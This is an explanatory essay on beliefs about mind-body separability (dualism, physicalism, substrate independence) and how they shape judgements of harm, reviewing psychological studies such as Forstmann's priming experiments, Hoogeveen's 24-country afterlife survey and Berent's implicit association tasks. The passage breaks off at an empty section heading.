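# How beliefs about the separation of mind and body affect judgements of harm to minds

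## What does it mean to see a mind as separable, and why might that bear on harm?

Mind–body separability is the idea that a mind could exist apart from the body or machine that now carries it. Philosophers and religious thinkers have argued over it since antiquity. Psychologists later began to study what follows when ordinary people hold some version of the idea. They ask whether these people neglect their own bodies, how they judge an injury to someone else's mind, whether they think anyone can harm unconscious or dead people, and how they view minds that might one day run on computers.

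People who agree on all the physical facts can still disagree about whether a mind has been harmed, if only some of them think the mind is separable from the body. For example, a man might fall from a ladder and suffer brain damage that leaves him unable to follow a conversation or recognise his sister. Someone who takes the mind to be the working of the brain will say that the fall damaged his mind. Someone who thinks that a soul uses the brain as its instrument can say that the man himself is intact and has lost only the means to show it. In a future with the technology for it, a technician might switch off a computer running a *digital human*, a hypothetical person whose brain and body the computer simulates in full detail. The judgements may well be reversed in this case, because the first observer may think that a person has died, while the believer in souls thinks that only a machine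 has stopped.

Judging harm also requires a view about which beings can be wronged. Many philosophers think what matters is *sentience*, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and suffering. Others, as the Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* sets out, think the capacity for consciousness is what matters, and still others emphasize certain desires or agency, which a being might have without being conscious. Psychologists can study *mind perception*, the mental capacities people attribute to a being whether or not it has them, without settling this dispute.

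### Dualism, physicalism and substrate independence

*Dualism* is the belief that mind and body are two distinct things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism and Mind* describes its most basic form as substance dualism, the view that mind and body are different substances. René Descartes, who gave this view its standard modern statement in the seventeenth century, took a substance to be something that can exist by itself, so he thought a mind could in principle exist without a body. Property dualists, however, think that a human being is one physical thing with both physical and mental properties, which doesn't commit them to the view that a mind could exist without a body.

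Dualism is a minority view among professional philosophers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003) reports a 2020 survey in which 22 per cent accepted or leaned towards it, compared with 51 per cent for materialism. Lay people may differ, and some psychologists suspect that even those who reject dualism tend to reason tacitly as if minds were not physical. This tendency is called *intuitive dualism*.

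Physicalism, a term many philosophers use interchangeably with materialism, is the belief that the mind is, or wholly depends on, physical matter such as the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) explains this dependence with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. A dot-matrix picture can be symmetrical or cluttered, yet it consists only of dots and gaps, and two pictures can differ in symmetry only if their dots differ somewhere. Physicalists think minds depend on matter in the same way, so two worlds alike in every physical detail could not differ in what anyone thinks or feels.

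That picture leaves open which materials can support a mind. *Substrate independence* is the idea that a mind depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of, so a computer could have one. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, adopted a fairly modest version as a premise. He assumed that experience would arise if a computer reproduced the computational processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, for instance at the level of individual synapses. He did not assume that behaving like a person is enough to make a machine conscious.

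People usually arrive at this idea through functionalism, the doctrine that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a simplified example in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the wish to be rid of the state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. In humans, some kind of nerve activity might play this role. If a silicon state played it in a Martian or an android, they would be in pain too. Philosophers call this multiple realizability.

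A physicalist can accept substrate independence, and many do. Physicalists who only require that the mental depend on the physical can accept that a silicon system could feel pain. Those who identify each type of mental state with one type of physical state usually find this harder to accept, since silicon and nerve cells are physically unlike. Some objections to substrate independence are scientific and don't assume that souls exist. Thagard, in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, argues that all real information processing needs energy and that energy depends on particular materials, and he draws consequences for the moral standing of robots. Saad, in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, formulates a "biological requirement", the thesis that, at least under the actual laws of nature, nothing is conscious unless it has biological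 states.

Two people can agree that the mind is separable and mean nearly opposite things. A churchgoer expects her soul to outlive her body because she believes the soul was never physical. A programmer thinks his mind is a physical process that other physical things could carry out, so he expects that a machine could one day run it. The two views do not exclude each other. Functionalism is officially neutral between materialism and dualism, since it is logically possible for a non-physical state to play the role of pain, just as a nerve could.

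### Three beliefs behind one word

People who tell a researcher that mind and body are separate may be expressing any of three beliefs: that the mind is made of something other than matter (distinctness), that how well the mind fares does not depend on the body (invulnerability), or that the same mind could run on other material (portability).

A mind can be distinct from the body and still be harmed through it. Descartes held that mind and body act on each other, so a blow to the head could injure an immaterial mind. Epiphenomenalists hold that the mind is a by-product of the physical system and has no influence on it, so the mind may be distinct from the brain yet entirely dependent on it. Other traditions place the soul beyond physical harm. In the Bhagavad Gita, the body is mortal, but the soul within it is immortal and passes to another body at death. How much that would protect the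 man who fell from the ladder depends on what the soul includes. The Indian schools of Samkhya and Yoga treat it as pure awareness, so the loss of his memory and reasoning would seem to leave it unharmed. The schools of Vaisheshika and Nyaya also attribute will and cognition to the soul, which makes that conclusion harder to reach.

Portability, the idea that a particular mind could move to a different substrate, is another distinct belief. It does not require an immaterial mind, as Bostrom's premise shows, and it does not imply that minds are safe from injury, because anything that disrupts the underlying process also disrupts the mind. It is also a stronger claim than substrate independence. Someone could accept that a computer could have a mind but deny that it could have *hers*, because a detailed simulation of her brain might be a new person with her memories.

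Research instruments often blur these distinctions. *The mind is willing, but the flesh is weak* (Forstmann, Burgmer and Mussweiler, 2012) measured dualism with seven diagrams of two circles, labelled "body" and "mind", which were closer together in each successive diagram. Participants chose the diagram that best matched their idea of how the two relate. Widely spaced circles fit the churchgoer's view, but a programmer who thinks of his mind as software could also choose them. The paper also proposed treating physicalism as the absence of dualism, at the low end of a single continuum. That works for beliefs about whether mind and body are distinct, but it leaves no obvious place for a physicalist who thinks that minds can move.

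### What each belief predicts about harm

The psychological work began with the prediction that dualists will treat the body as a shell. Forstmann and his co-authors reasoned that people value minds above bodies, and that if the mind neither is the body nor arises from it, the body becomes a vessel or tool through which the mind deals with the physical world. Damage to a tool matters less than damage to its owner, so dualists should take less care of their bodies, a hypothesis they went on to test. The reasoning assumes that people place little value on their tools, or think that this one is replaceable. The first assumption doesn't always hold, since a violinist looks after her violin very carefully.

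A second mechanism in the same passage of the paper is that people may feel their minds to be "invulnerable to physical harm". The body's value hardly matters here, because the mind is safe whatever happens to the body. Both mechanisms predict that dualists will neglect their health, so evidence about diet or exercise cannot distinguish between them. They make different predictions about the man on the ladder. A dualist who sees his body as a mere shell can still believe that a damaged brain distresses or confuses the mind that uses it, whereas a dualist who thinks his mind is invulnerable should judge that the fall did it no harm at all. The two also differ over violence towards others, because only invulnerability gives a reason to think that a beating leaves the victim's mind unchanged.

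Dualism seems to point towards indifference to machines when it is combined with the belief that a computer has no soul and therefore no mind that anyone could harm. Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) considered a theological objection of this kind to the idea that machines can think. *Alan Turing's Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (2011) summarises the objection as the claim that thinking is a function of the soul, and that God gave an immortal soul to every man and woman but to no animal or machine. Turing answered that an omnipotent God could give a soul to a machine. The objection has usually been considered weak since then, though a later paper, *God, souls, and Turing*, disputes that opinion. Whatever one thinks of its theology, Turing's reply is useful for predicting what people will judge, because it shows that dualism alone does not rule out a machine with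 a mind. A dualist who has no further belief about who receives souls could regard a computer as another body that a mind might occupy.

Substrate independence leads to the opposite conclusion. If a mind is a pattern of activity, a digital human's suffering is real, and cruelty to it is as bad as cruelty to anyone else. Bostrom mentions the suffering of simulated people as a reason advanced civilisations might forbid simulations of their ancestors. But combined with a belief in portability, this view can also make destroying hardware look trivial. Suppose the technician's computer was one of two running the same digital human in step. Switching it off leaves the pattern running, so a believer in portability may say that nobody died. Much depends on whether the copies had begun to have different experiences, how old the backup was if there was only a backup, and whether two computers in identical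 states host one stream of experience or two, which philosophers dispute. The brain of the man on the ladder held the only copy of his mind, so the programmer sees his fall as a grave harm to that mind, whereas the churchgoer might see a broken instrument.

So a verdict alone is a poor guide to the belief behind it. A person who sees no harm in switching off the digital human may think it lacks a soul, or may be a physicalist who accepts something like Saad's biological requirement. A third possibility is *substratism*, giving a being less moral weight because of what it is made of, as speciesism does because of species. A pure substratist accepts that the digital human feels as much as anyone but still counts its suffering for less.

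Questions about pain carry a further risk because many lay people do not treat pain as a state of mind. The philosopher Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, reviews studies in which participants read about a soldier who is badly wounded, feels nothing during the battle, and is in agony afterwards. When asked about the battle itself, 70.2 per cent preferred the answer that the soldier has pain but does not feel it. Reuter and Justin Sytsma concluded that most people locate pain in the injured body part. Critics have replied that the answers shift with context and that the word "pain" may have several senses. Even if the critics are right, a participant could say that a digital human has no pain because it has no flesh to hurt, without having considered its mind. Asking about "consciousness" is hardly safer, because Reuter argues that the word belongs to academic vocabulary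 and that in ordinary talk "unconscious" means something like knocked out.

### Reading the numbers

Polls and experiments can show, within limits, what people believe about minds, though Turing thought it absurd to use a Gallup poll to settle whether machines can think. A few statistical terms recur in the results.

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together across people. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no straight-line relation. In one study, Forstmann and colleagues had students rate how healthy their lunch was just after eating it, and an independent coder rated the same meals from written descriptions. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.44. Squaring that gives 0.19, so roughly a fifth of the variation in one set goes with variation in the other. A correlation cannot show what causes what. If dualists drank less, dualism might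 be the reason, but a religious upbringing might equally encourage both dualism and drinking less.

Random assignment deals with that problem. Researchers let chance decide who gets which treatment, so upbringing, age and everything else balance out between the groups on average. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the difference can count as an effect of the treatment. In this field the treatment is often *priming*, which means giving participants a text or task meant to make an idea temporarily more active and then measuring a later response. Forstmann and his co-authors randomly assigned 66 German speakers to read a short text about either dualism or physicalism. The dualism readers then averaged 3.31 on the seven circle diagrams, where a higher score means more distance between mind and body, and the physicalism readers averaged 2.67.

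Cohen's *d* expresses such a gap in units of the standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread between people. The gap here is 0.64 points and the standard deviation is about 1.12, which gives a *d* of 0.57. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The *p*-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this big if the texts made no difference. For the circles, *p* was 0.024, or about 24 in a thousand. Psychologists usually call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05. This does not mean that the hypothesis has a 95 per cent probability of being true, and a value just under 0.05 from a few dozen participants is weak evidence until someone repeats the study.

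## Do ordinary people think minds are separable from bodies?

When psychologists ask people directly whether minds are separable from bodies, most samples score near the middle of the scale or slightly toward physicalism. Similar people treat minds as less physical than bodies when they answer questions about copied bodies or a dead grandmother, or do timed word-sorting tasks. Researchers still disagree about which results to trust, partly because the instruments measure different things.

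### Asking people outright

The seven circle diagrams that Forstmann and his co-authors used in 2012 are the quickest measure of belief in mind-body separation. Their midpoint is 4, so the reported averages of about 3.2 to 3.3 are on the physicalist side, where the circles are closer together.

Participants must decide for themselves what the overlap between the circles means. They might take it to mean that mind and body are the same stuff, that they constantly affect each other, or that they go everywhere together. Descartes, who thought that mind and body interact, could have chosen a heavily overlapping pair.

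Questionnaires remove some of this ambiguity. In *Are You a Closet Dualist*, the psychologists Berent and Sansiveri (2025) had participants rate 27 statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Thirteen were dualist, such as "The mind is not part of the brain but it affects the brain", and fourteen were physicalist, such as the claim that "mind" is only shorthand for the complicated things a brain does. With the physicalist items reverse-scored, so that a higher score always meant more dualism, 60 students averaged 2.91, slightly below the neutral 3. A later sample of 80 people, mostly students, had the same average. On 19 further statements about life after death, the two samples averaged 3.08 and 2.99, also close to neutral.

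In *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness*, Metzgar, Lombrozo and Graziano (2025) asked people the same questions about consciousness and digestion, a plainly bodily process. Participants rated whether each consists of something physical, whether something physical is necessary for it, whether something physical is sufficient for it, and whether it interacts with the physical world. The comparison is useful because "physical" is a slightly odd word for any process. People who hesitate to apply it to either one are probably reacting to the wording, while people who accept it only for digestion see consciousness differently. Participants generally gave digestion physical properties, but their judgements about consciousness were mixed. Those who believed more strongly in an immortal soul tended to give less physicalist answers about consciousness.

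Splitting the question into parts helps in studying harm. Someone who thinks a brain is necessary but not sufficient for consciousness will score as partly dualist on a questionnaire, but she still has good reason to think a brain injury could damage a mind.

Reuter's doubts about the word "consciousness" apply to the Princeton survey too. He counted 21,011 uses in a large corpus of American English, but roughly 13,000 of them came from academic articles and scientific blogs. In a database of conversations with children and adolescents, he found one use of such terms, compared with 4,348 uses of "hurt". However, when Graziano and Christian asked 202 members of the public to say in their own words what consciousness is, 89 per cent described something receptive, such as possessing or knowing. So people give the word a fairly consistent meaning when asked to define it, but that meaning doesn't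 show whether they think consciousness is physical.

### Copying a body

Duplication experiments can test whether people think minds are separable from bodies without using abstract vocabulary. If the mind is physical, an exact copy of a body should have a mind just like the original's. In 2012, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom tested whether five- and six-year-olds reason this way, using a machine that seemed to duplicate things. Mazor (2025) recounts in *Mind-body dualism as social signalling* that the children readily accepted that the machine could copy a live hamster, and that the copy would have the original's broken tooth and the marble in its belly. They were much less likely to think that the copy would share the original's memories and beliefs. Reuter reports that some researchers have gone further and argued that people do not attribute conscious experience to duplicated hamsters.

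Adults show a similar pattern. *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology* (Berent, 2023) cites several studies, including *Adults are intuitive mind-body dualists* (Forstmann and Burgmer, 2015), in which people thought psychological traits were the least likely to be preserved when a body was manipulated, for example by copying it.

In a copying task, participants may answer no because they doubt that the machine works or because they prefer saying no. Berent (2023), in *The illusion of the mind–body divide is attenuated in males*, therefore paired the copying task with one about the afterlife. She gave 240 people recruited online a list of 80 psychological traits. In one task they judged whether each trait would appear in a replica of a person's body, and in the other whether it would persist after death, when the body is gone. A dualist should expect the mind to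 be missing from the replica but present in the afterlife. A general habit of answering yes or no could not produce both results.

Half the traits concerned thought and knowledge, such as forming sentences or having the concept of a person. The other half were emotions and actions, such as anger and walking. All are psychological, so the choice to set them against each other needs explaining. Berent's reasoning is that people readily connect walking with legs and anger with a face, but cannot point to a body part for knowing something. If people think of the mind as non-physical, thoughts should therefore seem the most detachable part of it. The dualism score is the sum of two differences: how much more often a participant says that thoughts, rather than emotions and actions, survive death, and how much more often she says that emotions and actions, rather than thoughts, appear in the replica:

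*score = (thoughts − emotions and actions) after death + (emotions and actions − thoughts) in the replica*

Suppose a participant expects 50 per cent of the thoughts and 70 per cent of the emotions and actions to appear in the replica, and expects 40 per cent of the thoughts and 30 per cent of the emotions and actions to survive death. Her score is 0.10 plus 0.20, or 0.30. A strict physicalist, who thinks that the replica gets everything and that nothing survives death, scores zero. Someone who thinks that the whole mind, including anger, survives death and that none of it could appear in a copied body also scores zero, even though she is about as dualist as anyone can be.

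In the replica task, participants thought emotions and actions were significantly more likely to appear than thoughts (*p* < 0.001). In the afterlife task, the difference between the two kinds of trait was not significant, so half of the expected pattern was weak or missing in this sample. Participants in *Non-suicidal self-injury is linked to mind-body intuitions*, which used the same two tasks, also thought emotions and actions were more likely than thoughts to appear in the replica. But on average they thought the psyche as a whole was more likely to persist in a copied body than after death, as a physicalist would.

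There is also a rival explanation for why participants attributed emotions to a replica more readily than thoughts. A replica has never been to school, so participants who think knowledge has to come from experience might deny that it has any. That view was common in Berent's third experiment, in which another 242 people judged which of the same 80 traits are inborn. They tended to say that emotions and actions are inborn and that thoughts are not. Berent treats this as a consequence of dualism, since people who think knowledge is not in the body would conclude that nobody can inherit it. But beliefs about what is inborn could equally shape judgements about the replica, if people imagine it as a kind of adult newborn. The same worry applies to the children's judgements about the hamster.

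Berent has also found that people think knowledge is less likely than other traits to "show up" in the brain, although every psychological state involves the brain. Berent and Sansiveri describe a related error among educated Western adults, who judge someone's depression more likely to be innate and unchangeable when told that it shows up in a brain scan than when told that a behavioural test revealed it. A consistent physicalist should not treat the scan as evidence for this, because any depression must involve the brain somehow.

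These tasks do have one advantage over the circles, because researchers can use them to distinguish the programmer from the churchgoer. The programmer should expect a perfect replica of himself to have his memories, while the churchgoer can doubt that a replica would have hers, since the machine copied only her body.

### After death, in 24 countries

The largest body of evidence comes from stories about the dead. Hoogeveen (2022), in *To Believe or Not to Believe*, analysed answers from 10,195 people in 24 countries on six continents. Her collaborators recruited them from universities, personal networks and online panels. Each participant read about Bill, whose grandmother has just died, and said whether she could still be hungry, hear Bill's voice, have a functioning brain, love Bill, know his favourite food and want to talk to him. Hoogeveen classified the first three as bodily states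 and the last three as mental ones, and measured dualism by the difference between answers about the two kinds.

Participants said that mental states continued after death 47.39 per cent of the time, compared with 16.13 per cent for bodily states, and the figure for mental states was higher in every country. This is strong evidence that the distinction holds across countries. Earlier researchers had reported it in places including Madagascar, Brazil, Vanuatu and China, but the afterlife studies with adults that Hoogeveen lists had only 46 to 260 participants each.

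However, the most common answer, given by about 39 per cent of the whole sample, was that none of the six states continued. This was the most common answer in every country except China, India, Japan, Romania and Singapore. People generally think that if any states continue, love is more likely to do so than hunger.

The estimated gap between mental and bodily states was larger for more religious participants, ranging from 17.2 per cent for the least religious to 43.4 per cent for the most religious. Hoogeveen also randomly assigned readers to a story in which either a doctor told Bill that his grandmother was dead, or a priest or local equivalent told him that she was with God. Readers of the religious version were about 10 per cent more likely to say that a state continued, but they did not separate mental from bodily states any more sharply. The effect may have arisen only because "with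 God" already implies that she is somewhere.

Across countries, the connection with religion disappears or even reverses. Hoogeveen expected people in countries with stronger religious norms to separate mind from body more, but found moderate evidence against this. Singapore, China, India and Japan had the highest overall rates of continuation, though of these four, only India was seen as especially religious by its own participants. Hoogeveen points to traditions outside organised religion, such as ancestor worship, which over 70 per cent of people in China practise.

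People in different cultures also disagree about which states belong with the mind. Chinese participants in an earlier study thought that seeing and hearing would continue after death, whereas participants in the original American-style experiment did not. Another study that Hoogeveen reviews found that people across cultures reasoned similarly about biological and cognitive states but differently about social and emotional ones. When Hoogeveen moved hearing from the bodily list to the mental one, her own results held, though the gap became smaller.

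She then used this survey to check the circle measure. Hoogeveen registered in advance the prediction that participants who placed the circles further apart would also separate the grandmother's mental states more sharply from her bodily ones. The Bayes factor was instead 13.76 in favour of no relationship, which means the answers were nearly fourteen times as likely if the two measures were unrelated as if they were related. The survey had more than ten thousand participants, so a small sample does not explain the result. Researchers have used both instruments to measure "dualism", but a person's answer to one gives almost no information about their answer to the other.

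That result has plausible explanations. A physicalist who misses her own grandmother might place the circles on top of each other and still say that Bill's grandmother loves him. A Christian who expects a bodily resurrection may place the circles close together and say that the grandmother can hear Bill. And a person who places the circles far apart may still think that a mind needs a body to continue.

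### Timed associations

Stories and scales give people time to consider what they ought to think. Berent and Sansiveri tried to avoid this with a brief implicit association task, which measures how easily people associate two ideas. In each block of trials, a pair of labels, such as "body" and "solid", stays at the top of the screen while words appear one at a time below. Participants press one key if the word belongs under either label and another if it belongs under neither. They should respond faster and make fewer errors if the two labels seem to fit together.

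The first two experiments, with 32 students each, used the labels "object" (chair, table, ball, pen) and "stuff" (water, sand, snow, mud). Students sorted body words such as "hand" and "leg" more quickly and accurately when "body" was paired with "object" than with "stuff". The pairing made no difference for mind words, whether they named thoughts or emotions. This suggested that minds do not seem like objects, but not that they seem immaterial, because sand and water are physical too. In a separate rating task, 20 people placed "stuff" well towards the material end of the scale.

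The third experiment therefore contrasted "solid" (stone, brick) with "airy" (wind, smoke), a label the raters did consider ethereal. Another 32 students sorted body words more accurately alongside "solid", and mind words such as "knowledge" and "idea" faster and more accurately alongside "airy". The fourth and fifth experiments repeated the result with the 60 and 80 participants who also completed the questionnaires, and Berent and Sansiveri registered their plan for the fifth in advance.

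They then looked only at participants who scored below 3 on both questionnaires, 16 people in the fourth experiment and 28 in the fifth. These people still associated mind with "airy". The association showed clearly in their accuracy in both experiments, but in their speed only in the fifth. Berent and Sansiveri conclude that such people are "closet dualists". They compare the effect to what the philosopher Tamar Gendler calls an alief, an automatic response that persists despite a person's beliefs, such as disgust at vomit the person knows is rubber.

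The association seems solid, since it appeared in every experiment that tested it, but its meaning is less clear. "Knowledge", "belief", "idea" and "opinion" are abstract nouns, and people may associate abstract things in general more easily with wind than with bricks. Linking "inflation" or "copyright" with air more easily than with stone would not show that someone believes the economy is immaterial. None of the five experiments included a list of abstract words unconnected with minds, so they cannot show whether the association reflects dualism or just the abstractness of the words.

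The physicalists in these experiments also held fairly mild views. On the mind–body questionnaire, where 3 is neutral, the first group averaged 2.65 and the second 2.77, though Berent and Sansiveri describe the first group as staunch. The effect would be more surprising among people who averaged 1.5.

Mazor gives a different sort of evidence for hidden dualism. He cites an analysis by Uri Maoz and Liad Mudrik, who found sentences in neuroscience papers and textbooks such as "The brain decides when you will experience pain". This wording seems to separate the brain from the person, but it may just be a convenient way of talking, as when astronomers speak of sunrise.

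### Where the belief might come from

The psychologist Paul Bloom, one of the three researchers behind the hamster experiment, proposed the best-known explanation in 2004. On his account, people are born with two systems for understanding the world, one for objects and one for minds. Even young infants expect objects to be solid, to hold together, and to move only when something touches them. People use the system for minds to explain behaviour in terms of desires and beliefs.

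The two systems conflict whenever someone reaches for a cup of coffee. The hand is a solid object that moves although nothing has pushed it. The mind-reading system identifies the wish for coffee as the cause, but under the rules of the object system, a wish cannot push anything. Bloom suggests that people ease this conflict by treating the wish as something outside the physical world, an idea Berent has developed.

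If that is right, people who are less attuned to other minds should feel less tension and be less dualist. Berent reports this result for autistic people. In her study of the 80 traits, she looked for the same pattern in men, who on average do slightly worse than women on mind-reading tests. The men were more likely to think that a replica would have the original's thoughts, and less likely to think that psychological traits survive death. Across the sample, people who were better at judging what characters in short stories believe tended to have higher dualism scores, with a correlation of 0.24.

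That correlation accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in the scores, and careless answering could also explain it. Careless participants do badly on the stories and also fail to distinguish thoughts from emotions in their answers, which pulls their dualism score towards zero. Berent excluded one participant for inattention, but milder inattention would be hard to spot. She also cautions that her participants were Western and that the gender difference may not hold everywhere.

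Mazor reviews two other accounts before offering his own. The anthropologist Ernest Becker thought people came to believe in an immaterial soul because the belief made the prospect of death bearable. Michael Graziano, who co-wrote the Princeton survey, thinks the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, and that this model represents attention as an immaterial force because the physical details are no use for controlling attention.

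Mazor thinks all of these explanations assume that believing in dualism is useful, or at least that the belief results from useful habits of thought. He suggests instead that dualism is useful to *express*. People care about others to the extent that they think others can experience things, and suffering seems to matter more if it is something more than nerve signals. Someone who calls pain a mere brain state may therefore come across as cold. If people prefer friends and partners who talk as though experience is more than a brain state, everyone has a reason to talk that way.

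That explains public statements, but Mazor says he also feels the intuition privately. He doubts that it is innate, because evolution would have had little time to produce such an abstract belief. The version he developed with Lucius Caviola relies on self-deception. The surest way to convince others that you believe something is to believe it yourself, so the part of the mind that explains our behaviour to other people has no access to the reason we hold the view.

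Mazor offers this as a deliberately radical proposal, and he and Caviola are still testing its predictions. Some researchers have found that dualists report being more helpful, but Mazor notes that these studies rely on self-reports, and people who want to look kind will describe themselves that way. The questionnaire results also pose a problem for his proposal. If dualism were mainly a signal, people should profess more of it than they tacitly hold, but Berent and Sansiveri's students professed less. Mazor could reply that physicalism makes a good impression at a university, or that students expect no social reward from an anonymous form.

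Mazor thinks that people often decide first whom they want to protect and then attribute consciousness accordingly. He suspects this of Descartes, who denied that animals could feel and observed that his view cleared people of any crime for eating them. Researchers usually assume that people first form a view about minds and then judge who can suffer. If Mazor is right, a correlation between beliefs about minds and judgements of harm may exist because the judgements influence the beliefs. Bloom's theory gives no reason to expect this. Mazor nevertheless thinks that a full account will probably need all of the theories.

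### Are people dualists by nature?

Bloom argued that people are natural dualists, who assume without being taught that the mind is separate from the body and that the body is its vehicle. K. Mitch Hodge objected in 2008 that people can make judgements about the dead without assuming this separation. As Hoogeveen summarises the argument, people think about a dead relative as they would a living one who is out of the room. They consider her intentions and her relationship with them, which happen to be mental. On this account, people say Bill's grandmother "still loves him" because love matters to her relationship with Bill and hunger doesn't.

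Barlev and Shtulman argued in 2021 that any dualism people have is learned. They point out that the most common answer in most studies is that mental states, even love, end at death, which is hard to reconcile with a natural belief in minds that outlive bodies. They think ghosts, spirits and gods are common across cultures because these ideas are slightly counterintuitive, which makes them memorable and helps them spread. If everyone already expected minds to exist without bodies, stories about such minds would be less striking.

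Studies of children give this argument some support. Several researchers found that the tendency to separate mind from body after death grows with age, whereas under Bloom's theory it should fade with education. Five-year-olds have also already been taught by adults. As the psychologist Paul Harris has observed, adults are more likely to tell a child that his dead grandmother still loves him than that their bond ended when she died.

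Non-believers are an important test because they have supposedly rejected what their culture taught them. In a 2002 experiment with 84 participants, Jesse Bering found that over half of those who denied an afterlife nonetheless said that emotions and knowledge continued after death. In Hoogeveen's study, only 16.9 per cent of the 1,513 atheists who said they did not believe in life after death said that at least one of the six states continued. The studies used different stories, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large. The atheists who did say that a state continued still favoured mental states, and Hoogeveen suggests that some of them were playing along with the story.

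Hoogeveen also compared participants' answers about the grandmother with their stated belief in an afterlife. If dualism were a tacit default that some people learn to deny, many participants should reject an afterlife when asked but say that the grandmother still loved Bill. Only 5.8 per cent did this, while 19.4 per cent reported at least some belief in an afterlife but said that all six states had stopped. She concludes that the evidence better fits "intuitive materialism", the view of H. Clark Barrett and colleagues that people can regard a human being either as an agent or as a physical object, but by default see death as the end of both.

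Berent and Sansiveri have two replies. The first is that even indirect questions about the afterlife invite deliberate answers, so explicit beliefs can override the tacit bias. That would explain why people deny an afterlife in a survey but associate minds with air when working quickly. The second is that their claim was always a relative one, and Berent calls dualist intuitions "graded and relative". People also tend to believe that living things have an inner essence located in the body. This tendency counteracts dualism, so how bodily a trait seems may depend on which tendency is stronger at that moment.

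These replies make the position easier to defend by weakening it. Barlev and Shtulman could accept that people find thoughts less bodily than legs and still deny that anyone naturally expects a mind to exist without a body. And if two opposing tendencies can explain any mixture of answers, it is hard to say which result would count against the theory, unless its defenders specify in advance when each tendency will dominate. So far, there is good evidence that people in many cultures distinguish mental states from bodily ones, but much weaker evidence that most of them believe, even tacitly, that one can exist without the other.

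### Who counts as a dualist in an experiment

In most of this research, "dualist" means more dualist than other participants. Even the volunteers who had just read a text about dualism for Forstmann and his colleagues stayed, on average, on the physicalist side of the circles' midpoint. They were less physicalist than the volunteers who had read the physicalist text.

The same holds for correlations between dualism and behaviour. Such a correlation usually means that people with higher dualism scores behave differently from people with lower ones. In a sample that averages 3.2, most of that comparison may be between firm physicalists and hesitant ones. Convinced dualists, who expect their minds to carry on without their bodies, could be too few to affect the result, or could behave in some other way.

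None of the main measures includes a question about whether a mind can be hurt through its body. A participant who picks the fourth pair of circles, the middle of the scale, counts as more dualist than average, but she may still believe that a hard enough blow to the head would end her existence.

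## Does prompting people to think as dualists make them neglect their bodies?

In 2012, Forstmann and colleagues reported five experiments on dualism and care of the body, and all five produced the predicted results. The evidence is weaker than it appears, because the samples were small, nearly every result was close to the usual threshold for significance, and an independent researcher who tried to confirm the effect on behaviour found a less clear result.

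Forstmann's team tested whether dualism causes neglect by trying to change people's beliefs for a few minutes and checking whether they then treated their bodies differently.

### From a short text to a plate of food

In Study 1, the experiment described earlier, 66 German speakers each read about 300 words on either dualism or physicalism, believing they were testing material for a textbook. Even those who read about dualism then averaged 3.31 out of 7 on the circles, which is on the physicalist side of the scale.

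Participants then rated how well 26 statements about healthy habits described them, from 1 to 9. The statements covered diet, medical check-ups, exercise and hygiene, such as regularly going to the gym or always washing one's hands after using the bathroom. People who had read the dualism text averaged 5.10, and those who had read the physicalism text averaged 5.52 (*d* = 0.51, *p* = 0.047). Neither group described itself as neglectful. Reading the text cannot have changed how often anyone had already been to the gym, so at most it changed how people remembered their habits or how generously they interpreted a word like "regularly".

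Study 2 measured attitudes towards healthy living. Thirty men recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, unscrambled 16 sentences, supposedly as a test of language skills. Eight of the sentences expressed dualism for one group and physicalism for the other. For instance, mental states were "different from brain states" in the dualist version and "based on brain states" in the physicalist version. The men then rated the importance of 26 healthy activities from −4 to +4. Both groups considered healthy living important on average, but the dualism group gave lower ratings (0.84) than the physicalism group (1.43; *d* = 0.74, *p* = 0.053). The difference narrowly missed the conventional significance threshold of 0.05, though Forstmann and colleagues counted it as support for their hypothesis.

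Study 4 measured a choice rather than questionnaire answers. The researchers gave 42 people, 40 of them women, the texts from Study 1 and then an unrelated task. Participants could then enter a lottery for one of four cookbooks. The researchers classed the two on barbecue and desserts as unhealthy and the two on vegetarian and organic cooking as healthy. Thirty-three people entered. Seven of the 17 who had read about dualism chose a healthy book, compared with 12 of the 16 who had read about physicalism (*p* = 0.049).

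That result is fragile. The chi-square test relies on an approximation that works best in larger samples. Fisher's exact test, which doesn't need that approximation, gives a *p* of about 0.08. If one more dualism reader had picked a healthy book, the chi-square test would have given about 0.10. Choice of cookbook is also an indirect measure of concern for health, since some people choose vegetarian recipes for the sake of animals.

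Study 5 came closest to measuring how people treat their bodies. The researchers approached 53 students in a university cafeteria before lunch and invited them to a nearby lab for a study of memory. The students read a brief explanation of dualism or physicalism, then wrote an explanation of the idea in their own words and described where they saw it in their daily lives. They memorised a geometric figure, went to lunch, and came back to identify it. The researchers then asked what they had eaten.

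The students rated how healthy and balanced their meals were and estimated the calories. On a combined scale with an average of zero, the dualism group scored −0.23 and the physicalism group 0.25 (*d* = 0.66, *p* = 0.022). A coder who didn't know the hypothesis or which text each student had read also rated the written descriptions from 1 to 9. The dualism group's meals averaged 4.43 and the physicalism group's 5.52 (*d* = 0.56, *p* = 0.046).

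The coder's rating is the best evidence in the paper, but it depends on what the students wrote. A student who has just explained that her mind is part of her body may remember eating salad but forget the chips. Forstmann and colleagues also don't say whether the experimenters who met the students knew which text each student had received.

The Association for Psychological Science announced in a press release about the research, *Mind vs. Body?*, that people primed with dualism "preferred (and ate) a less healthy diet", but the evidence for what they ate comes from one lunch per person.

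### When ice cream makes people dualists

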